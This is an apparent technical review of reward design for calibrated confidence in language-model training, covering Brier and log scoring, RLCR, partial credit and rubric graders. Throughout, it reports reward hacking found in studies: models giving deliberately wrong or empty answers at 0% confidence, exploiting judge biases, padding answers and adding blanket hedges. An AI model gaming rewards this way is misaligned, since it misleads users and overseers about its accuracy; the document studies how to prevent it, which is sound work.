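Under the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, it earns −0.21 on average. It can earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana" for the year the Suez Canal opened, and stating 0% confidence. Only an answer that is certain to be right earns as much. The log score has the same flaw, since the answer with a 70% chance earns −0.61 on average and the wrong answer earns 0.

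Damani and colleagues observed this in training. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions correctly, and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell from 63% to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both zero, the best possible values, so a researcher who looked only at calibration would have judged the training a success. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that analyses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% ("How the training algorithm can override the reward, and how separate signals help").

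### RLCR for right-or-wrong answers

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds 1 to the Brier reward when the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Both guarantees that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the reward favours the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and the banana earns 0.

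The correctness reward has to be large enough for this to work. At 0% confidence, the Brier score alone gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding one point for a right answer makes the two rewards equal. At any higher confidence q, a right answer then earns 2q more than a wrong one.

The proof also covers other proper scoring rules. At some levels of confidence, a rule may penalize a right answer more than a wrong one, and the correctness reward must be at least as large as the biggest such difference. This difference is 1 for the Brier score. No finite reward is enough for the log score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

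RLCR weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under plain right-or-wrong grading, but less than 0.01 under RLCR.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model could answer many questions only by guessing. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and the mathematics results are averages over three test sets.

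| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model trained only on correctness stated 90 to 100% confidence for almost every HotpotQA answer, so its confidence numbers carried no information about which answers were right. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on each task. Its confidence numbers covered most of the range and separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

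Part of the gain could have come from the prompt, because RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis on HotpotQA, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR was not clearly better than training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The second model had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.78, well above RLCR's. But this approach requires two large models instead of one. It also did slightly worse on six sets of questions unlike the HotpotQA training data, with an average ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for the correctness-only model. An ECE of 0.21 is still a large error, and on such questions the RLCR model sometimes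 gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The gain also depended on the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the resulting model to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. This reward favors answering over abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so it doesn't train the model to make finer distinctions in confidence.

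### Three conditions for a combined reward

RLCR adds the same correctness reward at every level of confidence. Tan and colleagues considered all rewards in which a right answer earns f(q) and a wrong one g(q), and set three conditions:

- f rises with the stated confidence, and g falls.
- For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p.
- The expected reward for an honest report rises with p.

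They call a reward that meets these conditions "non-hackable". They use "confidence reward hacking" to mean answering wrongly on purpose, or abstaining, at low confidence because this earns more than an honest attempt. A model doesn't need a worse answer to do this, because it can lower its chance of being right to any level by sometimes replacing its best answer with gibberish.

In a weaker version of the conditions, the rewards may also stay level, so plain right-or-wrong grading qualifies. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meets the weaker version if and only if

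f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 at every q between 0 and 1,

and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0. If the two ratios are strictly negative everywhere, the reward also meets the stricter version. The equation is the earlier test for a proper rule in another form, and the requirement at zero confidence ensures that better answers earn more. For an honest report, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a trainer only needs to check it there.

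Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR violates that requirement, because at 0% confidence a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, an honest report earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the log score is worse, because an honest report earns less than that deliberately wrong answer unless p is above about 65%. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report under each formula.

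| Reward | p = 0 | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 0 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correctness and log score | 0 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 1 |

### When training finds the loophole

Damani and colleagues tested the log version on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model may also answer −1, which is always wrong. With RLCR, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 at 0% confidence almost every time. But on HotpotQA, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of hacking.

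Tan and colleagues found hacking on more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two random text sources from each question, which made a question harder if it depended on either source. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in percent.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
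|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This would be expected if the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Its responses in the last training step fit this explanation. For one question, all eight responses named the same company with 60 or 70% confidence. For another question, six of the eight responses were phrases such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, as were all eight responses for a third.

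However, the formula doesn't predict where hacking will occur. The doubled penalty barely affected accuracy on hard BigMath problems, even though the model solved only about a third of them. But on DeepMath, accuracy dropped to zero at every difficulty. The larger Qwen3-4B showed no hacking on DeepMath under the same rewards. Stable accuracy under a flawed reward may therefore just be luck in the choice of model or data.

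A small weight on the log score avoids the problem if the stated confidence also has a minimum. Tan and colleagues tested a weight of about 0.19 with a minimum confidence of 1/202. At that minimum, a right answer still earns slightly more than a wrong one. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

Giving up can also be useful. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence misleads nobody, and the doubled penalty in effect sets an abstention threshold of 50%. But a made-up answer at 0% earns just as much, and the user loses guesses that might have been right 40% of the time. Tan and colleagues describe how to set a threshold t deliberately, by subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. The expected reward for an honest report then rises with p only when p is above t. Applied to RLCR with t at 25%, this gives half the doubled-penalty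 reward plus a constant, so the model earns more by giving up whenever p is below 50%. A trainer who starts from RLCR should therefore set t to half the intended threshold.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Tan and colleagues order the rewards that meet their conditions by how they penalize mistakes in confidence. Correctness-only grading, which ignores the stated confidence q, is at the overconfident end. RLCR is in the middle, and at the other end is a hybrid that gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, lie between RLCR and the two ends. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misreporting a true probability of 70%.

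| Reward | Stating 50% | Stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The trained models mostly followed this order, with average confidence falling relative to accuracy as the rewards moved towards the underconfident end. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. These asymmetric rewards could be useful when a model can't learn its exact chances of being correct and the trainer would rather it err in one direction than the other.

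Rewards that score the answer and the confidence together can also lower accuracy, even though in theory they give the model no reason to answer wrongly. With the hybrid reward, Qwen2.5-3B solved 33.1% of easy DeepMath problems, against 53.1% with correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favour low-confidence responses early in training. These responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

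RLCR's reward may also have a smaller effect of this kind. On the hard questions in modified HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B abstained 27% of the time before training, 6% after correctness-only training, and 25% after RLCR training. With RLCR, accuracy was 18.9% instead of 21.3%. The small reward for improving a poor guess could explain this, although Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, almost stopped abstaining under the same reward.

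Some of Tan and colleagues' runs failed, probably because the model treated the confidence scale of 0 to 100 as running from 0 to 10. Its average stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising, even though its written analyses expressed near certainty. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

### The half-mark bonus

Both groups assume that an answer is completely right or completely wrong, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. The obvious way to extend RLCR to graded answers is to put the score s in place of the right-or-wrong outcome, so that the reward becomes s − (q − s)². For any given answer, the best confidence is then the expected score m, as in the earlier section on graded answers. But the reward no longer always favours the answer with the highest expected score. Multiplying out the square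 shows why:

s − (q − s)² = 2qs − q² + s(1 − s).

The last term is a bonus that depends only on the score. It peaks at 0.25 for half marks and is zero for full marks and for no marks, so it never appears under right-or-wrong grading.

Suppose a model can write either of two programs. The first is certain to pass exactly half the tests. The second has a 60% chance of passing all of them and otherwise passes none, so its expected score is higher, 0.6 against 0.5. If the model reports its confidence honestly, as 50% for the first program and 60% for the second, the first earns 0.25 plus the bonus of 0.25, or 0.50, and the second earns an expected 0.6², or 0.36. The reward therefore favours the first program despite its lower expected score, and would do so until the second program's chance of passing every test reached about 71%.

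The expected reward for an honest report is m − Var(s), which penalizes unpredictable scores. The penalty can reach 0.25, when an answer is equally likely to get full marks or none. That answer has an expected score of 0.5 but an expected reward of 0.25, so it earns less on average than an answer certain to score 0.3.

This penalty can also change the best answer to a question about a number. In the side-effect example, the model gave 0, 6 and 10 patients probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. With plain-distance credit, "six" has the highest expected score, 0.62, and "five" has 0.60. This version of RLCR subtracts the variance of the score, which is about 0.056 for "six" and 0.030 for "five", so the expected reward is 0.564 for "six" and 0.570 for "five". The model therefore does best by answering "five", even though it gave that number zero probability.

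The stated confidence is accurate for whichever answer the model gives, so this is neither shading nor a misreported expected score, and a calibration test would not reveal the problem. A user might prefer a reliable half-success to a risky attempt at full success, but a trainer who shares that preference should build it into the grades. Here the preference comes from a term meant only to make the model report its confidence honestly.

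### Two repairs

One repair uses the abstention rule for graded answers from the previous section, under which an answer earns s − t at a target of t and abstaining earns 0. Suppose a stated confidence of q means that the model would answer at every target below q and abstain at every target above it. Adding up its rewards over all targets gives

∫₀^q (s − t) dt = qs − q²/2,

and doubling this gives 2qs − q², which is the extended RLCR reward without the bonus. Its expected value is

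2qm − q² = m² − (q − m)².

This is the formula for right-or-wrong answers with m in place of p, so both guarantees still hold. The best confidence is the expected score, and the best answer is the one with the highest expected score. The program certain to pass half the tests now earns 0.25, and the riskier one earns 0.36. In the side-effect example, "six" earns 0.384 and "five" earns 0.360.

The training code needs only one small change, squaring the score in the first term, because 2qs − q² equals s² − (q − s)². With right-or-wrong grading, s is 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing, so Damani and colleagues' formula doesn't show which version to use for answers that can earn partial credit.

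For right-or-wrong answers, the same averaging gives RLCR's original reward. He and colleagues trained on stated targets rather than stated confidence, and report calibration comparable to RLCR's for a model with 4 billion parameters and a lower rate of overconfidence for one with 30 billion.

The other fix keeps the extended formula but gives the confidence penalty a smaller weight w, so the reward is s − w(q − s)². An honest report then has an expected reward of m − w × Var(s). Since the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, the answer with the highest expected reward has an expected score at most w/4 below the highest available. With w at 0.2, that gap is at most 0.05. The riskier program's expected reward is now 0.552, above the 0.50 that the certain half-mark still receives.

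This repair limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Under right-or-wrong grading, any weight up to 1 guarantees that the best answer earns the highest expected reward, but with graded scores, no positive weight does. However small w is, an answer with a certain score can earn more than one with an uncertain score that is only slightly higher on average. A low weight also lets a bonus for sounding sure shift the stated confidence more easily, as with the Brier reward earlier.

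Squaring the score has a drawback as well. Trainers often give partial credit because full success is rare early in training, but the expected reward is now m², which is nearly flat for low scores. Raising an expected score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Combining the two repairs avoids this:

(1 − w)s + w(2qs − q²).

An honest report earns (1 − w)m + wm² under this reward. When w is 0.2, the same improvement adds 0.086 to the reward, and the answer with the highest expected score always earns the most. A confidence error lowers the reward by w(q − m)², the same amount as in the repair that only lowers the weight. So a trainer who can change the formula gains nothing by keeping the half-mark bonus.

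These rewards all favour the answer with the highest expected score, which under plain-distance credit is still "six", so none of them discourages hedged answers in general. With a rubric, the trainer can also avoid the bonus by asking for a separate confidence on each right-or-wrong criterion (see "Rubric grading and what it pays for caution and confidence").

### The general form and its precedents

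All the rewards that keep both guarantees for graded answers come from the tangent construction for proper rules, with one added requirement. The curve G must not only be convex but also rise with q. The reward is then

G(q) + G′(q)(s − q),

the height at s of the tangent that touches the curve at q. By the same argument as for proper rules, with m in place of p, the honest report is the best and earns G(m). Because G rises, a better answer earns more. G(q) = q² gives 2qs − q², and G(q) = (1 − w)q + wq² gives the combined repair.

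In these terms, Tan and colleagues' theorem requires G to be convex and not to fall at zero. A trainer can therefore adapt any of their non-hackable rewards to partial credit by paying

s × f(q) + (1 − s) × g(q).

An answer with a score of 0.8 earns 80% of the reward for a right answer plus 20% of the reward for a wrong one. The model would earn the same on average if the grader marked the answer right at random, with probability equal to its score s. The overall chance of a "right" mark would then be m, so the guarantees for right-or-wrong answers apply with m in place of p.

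This works only if the reward is linear in the score s. Adding a term that depends only on s doesn't change the best confidence to report, but if that term is nonlinear, such as s(1 − s), answers with the same expected score can have different expected rewards.

Statisticians had already published most of this theory in other settings. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, credit Savage (1971) with starting the work on which loss functions make the mean the best report. That work covers only the stated confidence. Frongillo and Kash prove a theorem that also covers the choice of answer. In it, a forecaster chooses an action and reports the loss it expects from that action. The theorem gives a loss function that is lowest on average when the action is the best available and the reported loss is accurate. If the action is the model's answer and its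 loss is 1 − s, their construction becomes the general form above. Their paper doesn't deal with training language models, and neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on graded answers.

Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of pairing in finance in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall* and introduced the term "Bayes pair". According to *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), under fairly natural assumptions, no scoring rule can in most cases elicit the expected loss without also asking for the action, but one can once the best action is known.

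The mean and the variance form a Bayes pair under squared distance. In the side-effect example, a model that earns squared-distance credit does best to reply "five" and state an expected score of 81%. The credit is one minus a hundredth of the squared error, so a user who knows the formula can work out that the model's variance is 19, a typical error of more than four patients.

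## Rubric grading and what it pays for caution and confidence

The rewards in the previous section that kept stated confidence honest all compared it with the mark the answer earned. Rubric graders usually don't make this comparison. They check whether a reply mentions certain facts, gives certain advice and, often, admits some doubt. Many of these replies express confidence through phrases such as "this is probably" or "I can't be certain" instead of a percentage, and the grader scores the phrases themselves.

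### A five-criterion example

Suppose someone started taking an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure pill, three weeks ago. They now have a dry cough, a known side effect of these pills, and ask a model what is causing it. A rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the pill as the likely cause | 7 |
| Advises against stopping the pill without asking the prescriber | 5 |
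| Lists symptoms that need emergency care, such as a swollen face | 5 |
| Acknowledges uncertainty about the cause | 3 |
| Recommends an antibiotic | −5 |

The judge sets xᵢ to 1 if the reply meets criterion i and to 0 if it doesn't. With wᵢ for the points, the usual reward is

R = (sum of all wᵢxᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ),

with any result below 0 raised to 0. A reply that names the pill, advises against stopping it and adds "I can't be certain that the pill is to blame" earns 15/20, or 0.75. Without the last sentence it earns 0.60.

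The sentence earns 0.15 whether the pill has a 55% or a 99% chance of being the cause, given what the model knows, and it earns the same in a reply that attributes the cough to a cold. Nobody checks what caused the cough, so the reward favours adding the sentence to every reply, and the user can no longer learn anything from it. A Brier term would limit how far a bonus for caution shifts the stated confidence, but this rubric doesn't have one.

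Some trainers also give points for each fault that a reply avoids. In the example, the total becomes 25 points and expressing doubt earns 0.12. An empty reply now earns 5/25, or 0.20, because it doesn't recommend an antibiotic.

A grader who knew the true cause could fix the uncertainty criterion by giving the 3 points only to replies that express doubt about a wrong cause or state the right cause without doubt. If the named cause has probability p of being right, expressing doubt earns 3(1 − p) points on average and leaving it out earns 3p, so doubt scores higher only when p is below 50%. But trainers mostly use rubrics for questions that have no answer key.

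### Uncertainty criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and physician-written rubrics whose criteria are each worth between −10 and +10 points. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which the user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The rubric gives 5 points for appropriate hedging and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. The researchers' own clinical assistant replied that it could not make a diagnosis from so little information and received all 10 points.

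The caution is clearly warranted in this case. Because each HealthBench conversation has its own rubric, the physicians can reward doubt only where they think it is appropriate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes how physicians labeled some of the prompts as involving uncertainty that more information would reduce, uncertainty that medicine can't currently resolve, or no uncertainty. Training on rubrics written for each conversation could teach a model which kinds of question call for caution, which would be an improvement on the criterion in the cough example.

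However, these labels describe the uncertainty in the question, which can differ from the model's. A small model may have only a 60% chance of recalling the standard dose of a common drug. A physician writing the rubric would see no uncertainty in that question, and so no reason to give points for admitting doubt. Conversely, a rubric can reward doubt when the model has good reason to be confident, because it has information from a decisive recent trial that the rubric's writer hadn't read.

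A criterion can also reward caution about a particular claim. In an example from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and gives 7 for discussing the trial evidence while leaving the effect uncertain. The original model made the claim, and the model trained on such rubrics did not. A general disclaimer at the end of the reply would not have avoided the deduction, so the rubric gives the model a reason to be cautious about the claim itself.

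Physicians agree fairly well on whether a reply meets hedging criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that they disagreed in 19.2% of hedging cases, the lowest rate of the seven themes, compared with 22.5% overall. This agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that replies which sound 70% sure are right 70% of the time.

### Judges and rubrics that favour certainty

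Even if a rubric gives points for doubt, the judge may take points away elsewhere because it scores hedged statements lower. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content, then asked five language models to mark each answer against a reference. The table shows how often two of these judges marked GPT-4's answers as right. People had already determined which of those answers were right.

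| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

Both judges score answers higher without hedges, whether the answers are right or wrong, so a reward based on their marks favours removing hedges however much the model knows. With the larger judge, removing the hedge gains 3 percentage points on right answers but more than 8 on wrong ones, so the incentive to sound sure is strongest where doubt is most justified. Human judges in the same study judged answers on correctness and largely ignored the hedges.

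In the cough example, hedging earns credit under the uncertainty criterion but can lose credit for naming the pill. Suppose it lowers the chance of credit for naming the pill by as much as it did for right answers in the table. With the smaller judge, the expected loss is 0.47 × 7/20, or about 0.17, slightly more than the 0.15 that the uncertainty criterion adds. With the larger judge, the loss is only about 0.01. The same rubric then gives assertive replies the higher expected score under the smaller judge and hedged replies the higher score under the larger one, regardless of what the model knows. The calculation is only illustrative, since those judges were marking short factual answers.

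These are old models, and the effect was smaller in larger ones, but later work found a similar bias in a task with more room for judgement. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score job interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with equivalent content, the hedged one using phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". The confident versions averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, and all seven models gave the confident versions higher scores on average.

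Judges that count errors can create the opposite incentive, to hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions, using a judge that compares each caption with a reference caption and checks the differences against the image. A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" is harder to fault than one that calls it red, so the researchers told the judge to treat hedging as an error when the image is clear. They also reduced the reward when a caption contained more than a certain number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". This second penalty doesn't depend on whether the image is clear, so a caption over the limit loses reward even if its doubts are justified.

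A rubric can reward certainty that the evidence doesn't support. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write grading rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question required a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. One model's rubric treated the lack of trials as proof of no effect. It gave 20 of 100 points for answering 0.0% for prevention, 15 for stating one percentage and 15 for avoiding uncertain language. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

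To measure how common such rubrics are, Qin and colleagues showed each rubric to another model and asked it to write the highest-scoring answer it could. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer made unsupported claims and scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models had written them. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers check for unsupported claims. For one set of 45 rubrics, with the same answers and scores, three versions of the checker gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. But rubrics based on a careful statement of what the documents supported were never exploited in 45 attempts, so a writer who knows that the question has no answer can avoid the fault.

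### What models learn from rubric rewards

None of this shows what happens when a model trains on rubric rewards for hundreds of steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time and the strong one 92%. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the newly credited criteria, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected.

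With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, according to the panel, the model's replies lacked most of what they were newly credited for. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel can also be wrong, although its members matched human experts about as well as experts match each other.

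Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. The headache criterion is an example. It asks for both an answer and a recommendation to seek advice, but the published explanation for its 5 points mentions only the recommendation. In another 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the reply had stated it, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as credit for mentioning the general topic.

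The second group, 16.6% of all false credits, includes replies that made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. If a criterion asks for "limited evidence suggests that saffron may help" and the judge accepts "saffron helps", the reply loses no credit for leaving out the doubt. Qualifiers in a criterion therefore encourage caution only if the judge checks that the reply includes them.

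A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run that used one, the panel preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents caused this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a format or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require verified correctness or the absence of a fault carried only 8.6%. Under such a rubric, a model can earn points by adding both doubtful facts and a standard disclaimer that does not tell the user which facts to doubt. They did not retrain with different weights, so the explanation is plausible but rests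 on a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up points lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on summed medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, about whether the reply got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also edited the untrained model's replies. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the reward varies by chance when a reply is reworded.

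The proposed remedy is to group related criteria, give credit only if a reply meets every criterion in the group, and cancel the credit if the reply does something disqualifying, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the detailed score, but the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the main decision.

However, grouping alone doesn't make expressions of doubt more honest. Suppose the grader of the cough rubric combines "names the pill" and "acknowledges uncertainty" into one 10-point group. Admitting doubt is then worth 0.5 times the probability that the reply names the right cause. This is 0.15 at a probability of 30% and 0.475 at 95%, so the model is rewarded most for admitting doubt when it has the least reason to doubt. A grouped criterion would have to specify when doubt is appropriate.

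*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models find a judge's biases by adding a known one. The researchers gave replies an extra 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a certain format, and tracked the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight training runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus.

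Wang and colleagues found that models exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies. On instruction-following tasks, models exploited a bonus for particular words after about 116 steps and a bonus for self-praise after about 478. The study did not test a bonus for confident or hesitant wording, but its results suggest that a model would exploit a judge's preference for confident-sounding replies early if those replies are right more often at the start of training.

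Randomly dropping criteria makes this kind of exploitation harder. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same selection for all replies to a prompt. Late in training, a stronger judge scored the models up to 3 points higher on hard HealthBench questions and up to 7 points higher on research questions. For the largest model on the research questions, the share of criteria that only the training judge credited fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

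The improvement may not extend to confidence. The researchers show that, before GRPO rescales rewards by their spread, dropping criteria only multiplies each reply's average advantage over its group by a common factor. In the cough example, the uncertainty criterion would be missing from about half the steps, but in the other half it would still reward expressing doubt regardless of the model's knowledge.

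### Graded and all-or-nothing factuality rewards

A summed rubric lets a reply offset an error with points earned elsewhere, so a trainer might instead require every statement to be correct. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their graded reward, VeriScore, splits a reply into claims, checks each one against retrieved documents and scores the reply by the share that the documents support. Their all-or-nothing reward is Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), described in the section on abstention. It gives 1 unless a verifier finds that the reply contradicts the documents.

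Suppose a reply makes four claims and one is wrong. VeriScore, a graded reward, gives it 0.75. Adding three safe but irrelevant facts raises the score to 6/7, or about 0.86, so VeriScore favours padding an imperfect answer with true statements. Binary RAR, an all-or-nothing reward, gives 0 with or without the added facts.

Both rewards favour leaving out uncertain details. If a biography has three claims with a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of being right, dropping the least certain one raises the expected share of right claims from 0.78 to 0.88. If the claims are independent, it also raises the chance that the whole reply is right from 0.46 to 0.76. Replacing an uncertain year with "in the early twentieth century" has a similar effect. The all-or-nothing reward gives the stronger incentive to be brief or vague in this example, so the formulas alone give no reason to expect more detailed answers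 from it.

But the trained models differed in the opposite direction. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including a version trained on a language model's rating of overall quality. The first column gives the share of claims in long answers that were wrong, and the second gives the share of short questions the model answered wrongly when it could abstain. The last column gives the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies to general requests.

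| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false statements. The VeriScore model's errors also fell sharply, but Chen and colleagues found that it tended to write general, superficial text. They explain that a model can exploit this reward by adding irrelevant facts or by making statements so general that they are trivially true. A reader of such general text sees few errors and may not realize that the model left out details it could have given with reasonable confidence.

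On short questions, the Binary RAR model abstained 55.2% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, and 27.5% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. If the original and trained models differ only in which questions they answer, training taught the model to withhold PopQA answers that were right only about 5% of the time, even though the reward gave abstaining the same score as a correct answer.

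The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the two rewards also verify claims differently. VeriScore gives no credit for a true detail that the documents don't mention, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. This difference alone could push the VeriScore model towards general statements that any document would support.

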